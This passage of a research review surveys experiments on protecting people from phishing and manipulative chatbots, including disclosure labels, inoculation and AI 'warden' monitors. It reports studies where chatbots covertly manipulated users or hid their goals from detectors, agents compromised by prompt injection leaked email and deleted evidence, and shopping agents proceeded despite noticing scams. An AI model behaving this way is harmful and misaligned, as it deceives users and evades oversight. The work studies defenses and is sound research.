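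The page's content seemed to affect whether people clicked again. A click raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 percentage points when the page had none of the design features the researchers looked for, by 1.3 points when it addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake, and by close to zero when it also urged people to report suspicious mail. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email did slightly worse than pages that did not. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were more likely to click next time than people who left within ten. Hydari and colleagues suspect that people learn from a friendly page with no consequences that clicking is safe.

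These are good ideas, but they still need to be tested in a randomized trial. The university used different pages in different campaigns, so the effect of a page is hard to separate from the effect of the rest of its campaign. Employees also chose how long to read, so the results may reflect self-selection, as with the completed exercises at the hospital.

### The evidence in favor of training

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees for a year at 20 companies with the same European owner. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of simulated emails that succeeded dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

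The study had no untrained control group, so the only baseline is January, before the training began. The success rates of the 31 email templates ranged from 0% to 36%, so sending weaker ones later in the year could have produced the same decline. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on vacation and not reading their mail.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. They credit the feedback, but the figure is no evidence of learning, because most of these people would not have fallen for a second email anyway. Employees received about ten emails each, and 5.1% of the emails succeeded. If everyone had an independent 5.1% chance of falling for each email and learned nothing, 41% would fall for at least one, and 78% of those people would fall for only one.

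During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but were the victims in about 25% of the successful attacks. Time at the company seems to protect people, which may be because of the training or because they learn what the company's real emails look like.

The data from Rozema and Davis contain another favorable sign. Training reduced clicks on hard lures by about nine points more than on easy ones. They don't count this as a significant interaction, although a pattern this strong would arise by chance only 1.4% of the time, which would pass the usual 5% test. If the company spread its lures evenly, only about 170 people in the control group received a hard one, so another trial would need to confirm the pattern.

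Most of this evidence is compatible with a benefit of one or two points. The main exception is the 15-month trial in which the trained employees did worse. A benefit that size might justify a reminder that takes almost no time or money, but it is small for hours of compulsory courses, especially since an attacker can try repeatedly.

### How one report can protect everyone

An employee who recognizes a phishing email and deletes it protects only one inbox. If she reports it, the company can block the sender and remove the email from every other inbox. Reporting is the closest thing to a patch in the human part of the system, because one employee's report can protect the others without their having to learn anything.

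In *Phishing in Organizations*, a company gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious mail. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a real attack reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 of them would report it, and one would probably do so within five minutes. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15-month trial. In the last five months, they reported emails from 252 real phishing campaigns, which comprised 28,830 emails in total.

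Many reports were wrong, since only about 68% concerned phishing or other malicious mail, or 79% if spam counts as correct. But a false report does much less harm than ignoring a genuine email, because a second, stricter filter can check it. At this company the filter handled most of the reports, and the IT staff decided only about 1.5 cases a day. Employees can therefore be very suspicious when they report, even though the same suspicion would be harmful if it stopped them from answering their mail.

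Rozema and Davis measured how often the first report of a simulated email came before the first click. Their summary gives a range of 36% to 55%, but their detailed results show a rate of 52.9% overall (9 of 17 email templates). In those results, the rate by group ranged from 29% for employees who had done the exercises to 75% for those who had only watched lectures, though each group's rate is based on few templates.

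Employees reported 9.6% of the emails and clicked on 10.4%. If people who report are as quick as people who click, the first response will be a report 48% of the time, so about half is roughly what one would expect. To get a report first three times out of four, the company would need three reports for every click.

A report that comes after the first click can still prevent later clicks if the company acts on it quickly. When the first report preceded the first click, the gap was typically about half an hour, so Rozema and Davis recommend an automatic response. An IT department that reads its reports the next morning would lose most of the benefit.

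It is less clear how to get more people to report. The reporting rate rose from 8.9% to 9.7% with the compulsory courses, but that difference could easily be due to chance. At the university, people who clicked and then received the lesson became about 0.8 percentage points more likely to report the next email. Lain and colleagues found that people who received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more. But their comparison group included people who had only reported harmless mail and who may have been less active to begin with.

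Reporting works best against an attacker who sends the same email to many people. If a spear-phishing email goes to only one executive, no colleague can report it. An LLM can also write a different message to each employee, which makes it harder for a company to find the others after one report. The messages may still share a link or a fake login page, and a filter can search for those.

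## Experiments: warnings, labels and disclosure

A company can delete a reported phishing email from every inbox, but it has no equivalent remedy for a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, so people need protection before or during the conversation. The cheapest protection is a notice on the screen. In recent experiments on political opinion, warning people about an attempt to persuade them cut its effect roughly in half, but telling them that the other party was an AI made no difference. Even a warning that the chatbot would promote certain products did little to help shoppers.

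### How people respond to persuasion they recognize

The theory behind these notices comes from consumer research. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and how they draw on that knowledge when someone tries to persuade them. A shopper who learns that a friendly stranger works for the store will see the friendliness differently. She may still buy, but people tend to resist persuasion more when they recognize it.

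A reader can notice that a blog post is an advertisement, and she can also understand that it is meant to change what she buys. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled results from 61 papers. On average, disclosure made people like the brand less, find the message less credible and resist it more. Recognizing the advertisement helped people remember the brand but did not change their opinion of it, whereas understanding the advertisement's intent did change their opinion.

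If that is right, a label that identifies a message's source will protect people only when it makes them think about the message's purpose.

### Disclosing an AI's identity or its purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of disclosure on 1,500 UK adults in July 2026. Participants talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and followed the fact-heavy instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues had found most persuasive. The researchers picked issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment had changed many minds.

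Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the notices differed by group. One group saw none. A second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, and a banner with the same message stayed on screen throughout the conversation. The third group's card had the same badge, but also said that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and quoted word for word its instructions to hide this. The third group's banner repeated the chatbot's purpose.

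| Notice | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the AI label bigger than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost 98% of the participants who saw the label remembered it, but they already knew what it said. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% to 99% said afterward that they had talked with an AI. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

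An AI label might do more for someone who really is fooled, like the volunteers who spent a week with an artificial friend, because a friendship depends much more than a factual argument does on who the other party is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which conversations were about as persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human, possibly because a factual argument is just as good from either.

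People who knew the chatbot's purpose looked harder for flaws in its arguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. They also sent slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. These results fit the theory of persuasion knowledge, but the researchers asked about people's reactions only after measuring their opinions, so they can't show that the extra scrutiny caused the resistance.

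The experiment also can't show which part of the longer card worked. Some participants may have reacted more to the chatbot's orders to hide its purpose than to the purpose itself. If a campaign gave no such orders, its card would be less damning and might protect people less.

A notice might also change what people report without changing what they think. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change her mind may not want to admit that it succeeded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions only with rating scales, so pride could account for some of the drop.

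### A warning about chatbots in general

A warning can also mention persuasion without disclosing anything about the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a few sentences about LLMs in general. They said that LLMs can sound confident, that they make honest mistakes, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, so they "may present information in a biased or selective way".

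In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Across both, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The reduction was small in absolute terms, about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots had not moved people very far. But the 48% may understate the protection. The chatbot usually argued against the participant's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time even if nobody argues with them. Some of the measured change was therefore probably not persuasion, and no warning could have prevented it.

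In the second experiment, some participants also learned that this particular AI had been instructed to persuade them, and in which direction. This specific warning reduced the change by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, which is not a detectable difference. Each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so a specific warning could still be better. But the result suggests that much of a warning's effect comes from simply raising the possibility of persuasion, which the "AI generated" label did not do.

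### A "Sponsored" label in an online bookstore

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied choices instead of opinions. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one to receive from a catalog of about 5,500. They had randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each person to be labeled in the study's design as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the rest talked with one of five LLMs, which recommended books.

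Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
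| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The effect was large when the researchers told the model to sell, and it was similar for all five models.

The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Judging from the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the unlabeled chatbot raised that share by about 41 points. Even a drop of 12 points would remove only 30% of that increase, well short of the reductions in the political experiments. The comparison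 is also a little less reliable because the labeled and unlabeled groups took part in separate studies two weeks apart.

The chatbots' tactics help explain why the labels had so little effect. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model played down the alternatives this way. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. A "Sponsored" label shows which book the store is promoting, but not that the chatbot is underselling the others. Some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

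### Why notices worked for politics but not for books

Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's advice. Their final test supports this. Participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and they chose again after the researchers had explained the whole experiment. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the labeled group, the same as in the groups that had seen no labels. Some people evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. But most of those who had kept their book still kept it, so few of them seem to have felt cheated.

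Prior opinions may matter too. A voter who distrusts a chatbot can fall back on what she thought before, but a shopper looking at five unfamiliar books has much less to fall back on, since her information about all five comes from the chatbot she has been told to distrust. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that their disclosure worked differently for people who had initially supported the policy and those who had opposed it. That comparison doesn't test whether the effect depends on how firmly people held their views.

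The difference may also come partly from the measurements. A rating scale registers any change, while a choice changes only when one option overtakes another. Suppose a shopper would rate another book 3 points above the sponsored one, but the chatbot's sales talk adds 12 points to the sponsored book's rating. A warning that halves the effect of the sales talk still leaves the sponsored book 3 points ahead, so she picks it. Her ratings would show that the warning worked very well, even though it didn't change her choice.

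Another possible explanation, less favorable to warnings, is that people resist more in what they report than in what they do. In their first experiment, Orchinik and Rand asked participants to direct a $100 donation to one of two charities, but they averaged the answer with four opinion ratings, so the published effect doesn't show whether the warning changed which charity participants chose.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing shoppers a card like the one in the political experiment, with the chatbot's instructions quoted in full. If shoppers still bought whatever the chatbot promoted, wording would no longer be a good explanation for their choices.

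### Practice with weakened manipulation

Notices work on the spot, whereas inoculation, or "prebunking", prepares people in advance. It warns them that someone may try to mislead them and gives them practice with weakened examples of manipulation, so they can recognize real attempts later. The term "inoculation" comes from an analogy with vaccines.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants, that followed inoculated people over time. The experiments tested three formats. A text prepared readers for a misleading petition about whether scientists agree on climate change. In the online game Bad News, players built a following by spreading comically bad misinformation. A short video explained how emotional language can mislead.

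The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 means the average inoculated person did better than about 62% of the comparison group.

| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No detectable effect |
| Video | 0.30 | Not tested in the main experiment | 0.23 |

The text's effect fell by almost half in about a week. The video's effect was much weaker at first but faded less, at least in this experiment. Maertens and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the effects of videos lost statistical significance within two weeks, so the evidence on how long those effects last is mixed.

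How long the protection lasted depended mainly on how much people remembered, and less on their motivation to resist. Among people who watched a second video after nine days to refresh their memory of the lesson, the effect was 0.44 at 29 days. A second video that stressed the danger of misinformation without repeating the lesson helped little. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* says that reminders can extend the effects of inoculation to three months or more. Maertens and colleagues caution that psychological inoculation protects people less than a medical vaccine does and wears off faster.

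Persuasive chatbots pose a further problem. These experiments tested people on a petition, headlines and social media posts, and the video taught viewers to watch for emotional language. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had instructions to build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion, so even someone who had learned the video's lesson might have found nothing to object to.

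Teaching people about the chatbot itself may transfer better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game in which the player acts as an LLM in training. Players guess the next word, imitate model answers and choose the replies that would earn the highest reward. The game includes some examples of persuasion. The comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

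The 274 participants then each talked with one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money from them by any means, and the third recommended hotels, favoring some over others. The odds of doing what the chatbot wanted were 42% lower among people who had played the game. If half the comparison group had complied, about 37% of the players would have. The margin of error runs from almost no benefit to a reduction in the odds of about two thirds. The researchers tested people right away, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

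### Better judgment or more suspicion

A warning or a game, like a phishing course, can seem to work just by making people suspicious of everything. To debate whether inoculation does this, researchers have used signal detection theory, which separates how well people judge content from how suspicious they are.

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos both helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. Sander van der Linden, a coauthor, also worked on the original evaluation of Bad News.

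*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) disputes the evidence that the game Bad News helps players tell true headlines from false ones. An earlier reanalysis by two of these researchers found that, in all but two cases, the game made players more inclined to call any headline false and no better at telling which ones were. In one exception, the true headlines were so well known that players could hardly have rated them any higher. In the other, a study in India, all players judged the same first set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterward, so the second set may have been easier.

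Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the Indian study with 150 people of Indian nationality, half of whom saw the two sets of headlines in reverse order. The game did not improve players' judgment and, this time, did not make them more suspicious either. But each set had only two true headlines, and the experiment was too small to detect a slight benefit reliably. Several larger experiments that the researchers list found improvements in judgment of 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations. It seems most likely that the game improves judgment very slightly. Seabrooke and colleagues did not test the videos, so their results do not challenge Simchon and colleagues' more favorable finding about those.

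Seabrooke and colleagues point out that people encounter far more true news than false, so even a small rise in general suspicion could do more harm than good. The same concern applies to honest requests. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, players were less likely to comply with each of the three chatbots, including the one collecting for charity. Those who did give to charity gave more than donors in the comparison group (about $72 against $63), while those who paid the malicious chatbot paid it less ($43 against $61). The researchers interpret this as a sign of discernment. It may be, but the groups averaged fewer than 50 people, and the amounts cover only players who paid.

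We can learn even less about discernment from the political experiments, because every chatbot in them was trying to persuade. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in participants' trust in generative AI, and a drop of much more than 2 points out of 100 is unlikely given their data. That is reassuring, but people can still trust AI in general and ignore good advice from a particular chatbot.

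Tarsney's definition of deception shows why resistance to persuasion is not always a benefit. Suppose a woman rates a policy at 50 and would rate it at 60 if she had seen all the evidence and had time to think. With no notice, the chatbot in the British experiment might move her to 62.6, which is 2.6 points too high. With its purpose disclosed, it might move her only to 56.3, which is 3.7 points too low, so the notice would leave her slightly further from her considered opinion. If she would have stayed at 50 after seeing all the evidence, the same notice would have halved her error. A better experiment would include some chatbots that argue honestly for well-supported conclusions and test whether they still persuade people who see a notice.

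### Repeated notices and dishonest operators

Each participant in the political experiments had only one conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their disclosure may become less effective as people get used to it. The risk is probably greater for a general warning. If every chatbot displayed one, people would see it mostly in conversations where nobody was trying to manipulate them, and they might learn to ignore it, as they do with frequent browser warnings. A notice that appeared only when a chatbot had instructions to persuade would be rarer and more informative, but it would depend on someone disclosing those instructions.

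Operators have good reasons not to disclose. In the British experiment, disclosure halved the campaign's influence and made participants view its methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. A campaign that disclosed would therefore be at a disadvantage against a less scrupulous rival that kept quiet. If most campaigns did include a notice, people might come to assume that a chatbot without one had nothing to disclose.

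But when Salvi and colleagues told their models to promote books without being noticed, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. Chance alone would produce 20%, so the models lost about half their influence. A rule that drove sellers to hide their persuasion might therefore weaken it, even if some sellers broke the rule, but it would also make the remaining persuasion harder to detect.

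European law now requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, a kind of disclosure that made no difference in the British experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit. In their experiment, the survey page displayed the card, and the chatbot had no control over it. A company that hosts a model for other businesses could do something similar, since it receives their instructions and could check them against what users see. A scammer who runs a downloaded model on his own computer has no such host, so any notice would have to come from the messaging app or from software that acts on the victim's behalf.

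## Experiments: AI assistants that watch for manipulation

A protective assistant reads the conversation from the user's side, so it can warn someone about a scammer who discloses nothing. In one experiment, such an assistant cut a manipulative chatbot's success rate by more than half. But it also turned some people away from good advice, and the researchers did not test it against a manipulator that also tried to fool the assistant.

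### How an assistant follows a conversation

Each message from a patient scammer can look harmless by itself, so an assistant has to remember the earlier ones. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a system in which several LLMs share the work of detecting these scams.

1. A quick check of every incoming message looks for links, phone numbers and email addresses, since a scammer may use these to move the victim elsewhere.
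2. If the check finds any, the system compares them with the real contact details of whatever company the sender claims to represent.
3. One model judges whether that single message is a scam.
4. After the first three messages, another model summarizes the conversation, compares who the sender claims to be with who the sender seems to be, and sets a threat level. It repeats this every five messages if it sees no threat and every two if the threat is high.
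5. A further model combines the summary with recent messages and the results of earlier checks, and decides whether the conversation is turning into a scam.
6. The last model writes short, plain advice in the user's language.

With the running summary, the system doesn't have to reread months of messages at every step. It flagged all 83 romance scams in a public collection and made about six mistakes on 278 conversations that Adnan and colleagues assembled themselves. The moderation tools that Gressel and colleagues tested did far worse, but the chats in that test stopped before anyone asked for money. Accuracy on a collection full of scams is also weak evidence of how often a system would raise false alarms in ordinary life, where scams are rare.

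Once the assistant detects signs of manipulation, it can advise, interrupt or block. Advice leaves the decision to the user, who may ignore it. An interruption makes the user respond before continuing. Blocking protects even someone who is completely deceived, but a mistaken block stops a genuine message or purchase.

### Recognizing manipulation from the text

Smith and colleagues tested how well an almost perfectly informed assistant could protect people from manipulation. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them toward a harmful belief. About half of them saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, and then saw labels on each manipulative reply. They could open a label to see the tactic and the chatbot's hidden motive. Beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's goal without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them,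 a reduction of 78%.

The labels came from the manipulative chatbot itself, which recorded its chosen tactic before writing each reply, and no real scammer would supply them. When the researchers had an LLM label replies from the text alone, it agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. The chatbot was also instructed to back off when people resisted, so some of the protection may have come from weaker pressure. The 78% is better read as a sign of what accurate warnings could achieve than as a forecast for a working product.

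Detection is easier when the definition of manipulation is narrower. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service chatbots that exploit something a customer has revealed. In its example, an airline customer says they are very short of money and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The chatbot, which has secret instructions to promote the voucher, uses the customer's lack of money as a reason to recommend it.

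The researchers trained small detectors to separate this kind of pressure from ordinary sales talk. The best ones were right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose LLMs without this training averaged at most 62%, while guessing would score 50%. An assistant built from an ordinary LLM may therefore be poor at identifying the tactic in a single reply, though it may still detect pressure that builds over several.

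### The warden experiment

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, built an assistant from an ordinary LLM and tried it on 120 people. Each participant made decisions with an AI in four scenarios. In two of them the AI was honest, and in the other two it had a hidden goal:

- In the hiring scenario, it pushed the weaker of two candidates.
- In the file scenario, a coding assistant building a simple website tried to get access to the user's entire home directory.
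- In the board scenario, it pushed a bold business strategy although the data suggested that a safer one could pay more.
- In the investment scenario, a broker pushed an inferior fund that earned it a high fee.

Some participants also had a "warden", a second LLM that read the conversation but not the first AI's private reasoning. After each of the AI's messages, the warden either stayed silent or sent the user a private note. It was instructed to send a note only when it had evidence, such as false urgency, suspicious claims or growing pressure after a refusal. It could not block or change anything.

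The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. Its success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment scenario, 39 in the file scenario and 38 in the board scenario. It fell by only 19 points in the hiring scenario, which could be due to chance.

A warden may be less useful in hiring. In the investment scenario it could point to the expected returns, and in the file scenario to a permission that building a website doesn't require. Choosing between candidates involves weighing their faults, so honest and dishonest advice can sound similar. But each scenario had only about 30 manipulative conversations with a warden and 30 without, which gives each fall a margin of error of roughly 25 points, so the gap between hiring and the other scenarios could be due to chance.

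The warden also did some harm when the AI was honest, as participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden wrongly treated a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment scenario, it encouraged people who were already nervous about the worst case and cast suspicion on advice to maximize returns. The harm was milder in the file scenario because people usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading one file instead of opening a folder. In the board scenario, the warden moved people toward the better choice.

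The warden's value depends on how common manipulation is. It prevented 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and caused 8.6 per 100 honest ones. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, it does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If one in 100 is, a successful manipulation would have to be about 24 times as harmful as a missed piece of good advice for the warden to break even. Giving a stranger access to every personal file could easily be that much worse than refusing to share a folder, but hiring the second-best candidate is about equally bad whether a manipulator or an overcautious warden caused it.

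The experiment doesn't show why the warden worked. Its specific advice may have helped, or its notes may have alerted participants to the possibility of manipulation. Orchinik and Rand found that a few general sentences of warning cut persuasion by about half. Wachowiak and colleagues did not give any participants a fixed warning instead of a warden, so their human results can't separate these two effects.

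### Whether the warden must match the manipulator

The researchers also simulated 16,212 conversations across 14 scenarios, with LLMs playing both the users and the manipulators. In one set of conversations, they varied how capable the warden was.

| Warden | Manipulator's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As capable as the simulated user | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As capable as the manipulator | 10.8% |

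A strong warden was slightly better than a weak one, but even the weak one provided most of the protection. The human experiment is consistent with this, since its warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator. This is encouraging, because the people who most need protection can't count on having a better model than the attacker.

In the simulations, the manipulator's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only announce a risk. Telling the simulated user to be skeptical, with no warden, also worked fairly well, though several wardens worked better.

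However, simulated users obeyed the warden much more closely than people did, so these figures are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting human behavior. False alarms also did more damage, lowering honest advisers' success by 14.8 points. The manipulator's instructions did not mention the warden, so the manipulator had no reason to write messages that would reassure or confuse it. This made the test easy compared with the adaptive attacks that researchers use on AI models.

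### Interrupting without demanding too much

An assistant that detects manipulation accurately still has to get its user's attention. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points the chatbot used a manipulative technique, such as flattering them, favoring a brand or inventing personal memories, and then they had to make a choice. The assistant, a cartoon dog beside the chat, barked when it detected one of these techniques.

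| Protection | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alert during the chat, which users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| The same alert, but with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alert that people could dismiss had a benefit too large to put down to chance. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings, compared with 13% of those who saw this alert. Making people write a reply did not help and may have made the alert less effective, although that difference could be due to chance. The briefings may also have helped, but with only 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to confirm it.

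The alerts worked despite many errors. The dog barked at about four of the 18 turns the researchers had planned as neutral, so roughly a third of its alerts were probably false. It is also unclear how many choices improved, because some of the chatbot's suggestions were harmless apart from the accompanying flattery, and rejecting these counted as a success.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied threats from the user's own assistant. They secretly compromised AI agents and asked 303 people to use them for everyday and professional tasks. One agent ranked job candidates after reading a hidden instruction in a résumé. Another inflated the price of a travel option to favor a competitor, and a third leaked information by email and deleted the evidence.

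Each participant received one of three warnings. The rate of noticing anything unusual was 8.6% with a notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0% with an alert that halted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. These seem to be rates per task, because 85 participants (28%) noticed an attack at some point. Few could describe the attack correctly, only 2.7% of those who saw the notice and 17.2% of those who got the interrupting alert.

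The interrupting alert was clearly better than the notice at the start, but the results do not show that it was better than the constant reminder. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in one part of the paper, but groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their results. If the second set of numbers is right, the gap between the reminder and the alert is three people. The study also counted "unsure" as noticing. Every agent was compromised, so the study can't show how often these warnings make people suspicious of an honest agent.

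An interruption helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. The share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert for a cover letter, and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search. For travel plans and email, which take longer to check, it reached only 15%. These figures may rest on as few as 20 people per task, but the pattern makes sense. It also fits the barking dog, which interrupted people at the right moment and required very little of them.

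### AI agents that shop for people

When an AI agent shops for someone, that person may never see the website, so they rely on the agent's judgment instead of their own. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and 53 legitimate ones in a safe environment. They asked agents based on six LLMs to do ordinary tasks, such as buying a product or booking a rental, and recorded whether the agents paid or handed over information.

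When the researchers asked whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, but during tasks they stopped and warned the user only 75% of the time. They went through with the transaction in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. When asked about the sites that had fooled them, they recognized 95% as scams. Canfield and colleagues found that people show a similar gap between judging and acting.

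The agents often noticed a problem but carried on. In 45% of the cases in which an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private individual, which according to the site would not count toward the rent, and then sent it. Agents that explained themselves usually cited the user's request, sometimes treating a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. The agents were much more careful with secrets, going ahead with 28% of scams that required a payment but only 2% of those that required passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet.

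The researchers then added one sentence to the request given to three of the models: "some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details." This cut the share of scams that succeeded by 24 percentage points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference, so they seem to have needed a reminder to check more than a warning about the stakes.

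The added sentence also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed on legitimate sites by 3 percentage points. In 1,000 purchases, ten of them on scam sites, it would prevent two or three losses and stop about 30 legitimate purchases. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, since they can complete a legitimate purchase themselves. The real benefit may be smaller, because Wu and colleagues made sure every scam site showed a sign of fraud before the final step, and some real scam sites show none until the buyer has paid.

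### The risks of relying on an assistant

A protective assistant has to read the attacker's messages, so an attacker can use them to give it instructions. A scammer could hide an instruction telling the assistant that the sender is a trusted relative, and developers have no complete defense against prompt injection. Limiting the assistant to giving advice limits the damage, since the worst it can do is stay silent or advise badly. But people may take its silence as reassurance. Warnings may reassure them too. In the study of compromised agents, people who missed the attack often said they trusted the agents more after seeing reminders or alerts, because they took these as a sign of a careful system. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", in which warnings reassure people enough to keep them talking to a manipulator.

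The assistant also has to see private conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of participants rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They argue that the assistant should run on the user's own device, as some scam detectors on phones already do, although their prototype ran on the researchers' server. Even checking a link can expose the person who received it, because the link may contain a code that identifies them. Adnan and colleagues therefore replaced several outside services with models that people can run themselves, but their main model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far too many for a phone. A much smaller model may be enough. In the warden simulations, one of the two wardens that struck the best balance between protection and false alarms was Gemma 3 4B, which has only about 4 billion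 parameters.

An assistant that can steer people away from a bad choice can also steer them toward one. The barking dog changed people's decisions, but they didn't report being more aware of manipulation, and its designers call such a monitor a second layer of persuasion. The monitor's supplier may also have something to sell. For example, a retailer could offer a free shopping monitor that warns mainly about its competitors. In the customer-service study, 14 of 15 models pushed the option that a business had secretly told them to promote. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot it watches.

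People may also stop checking for themselves. This fear is reasonable, but there is no direct evidence for it because none of these experiments followed users for months. Researchers could test it by taking the assistant away after a few months and comparing its former users with people who had never had one. The result would matter most for scams that the assistant can't see, such as those carried out by phone or at the door.

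### Turning a human problem into a model-security problem

An assistant moves some of the work of spotting manipulation from a person to a model, which engineers can test repeatedly and update for every user at once. For example, the extra sentence in the shopping experiment reduced successful scams by 24 points, and a developer could add it to every copy of an agent in a day. The phishing courses in the workplace trials took far more effort and prevented at most one or two clicks per 100 emails.

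Jiang and colleagues' detectors needed a larger repair. The researchers wanted them to spot exploitation and to tell whether a business had ordered a chatbot's sales pressure or the chatbot had produced it unprompted. The detectors did the second task well until businesses instructed the chatbots to hide their goal. They then scored 53% on models left out of their training. Guessing scores 50% on this scale, and perfect sorting scores 100%. Retraining the detectors on a mixture that included hidden goals raised the score to 84%. Training on two other ways of hiding a goal also helped, so the repair partly carried over to a method left out of the training.

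The detectors did worse on unfamiliar material. When the researchers left one kind of customer vulnerability out of the training, the score for spotting exploitation fell from 84% to 73%. Developers of protective assistants would therefore have to keep up with attackers who study each new version, as developers of other AI defenses do.

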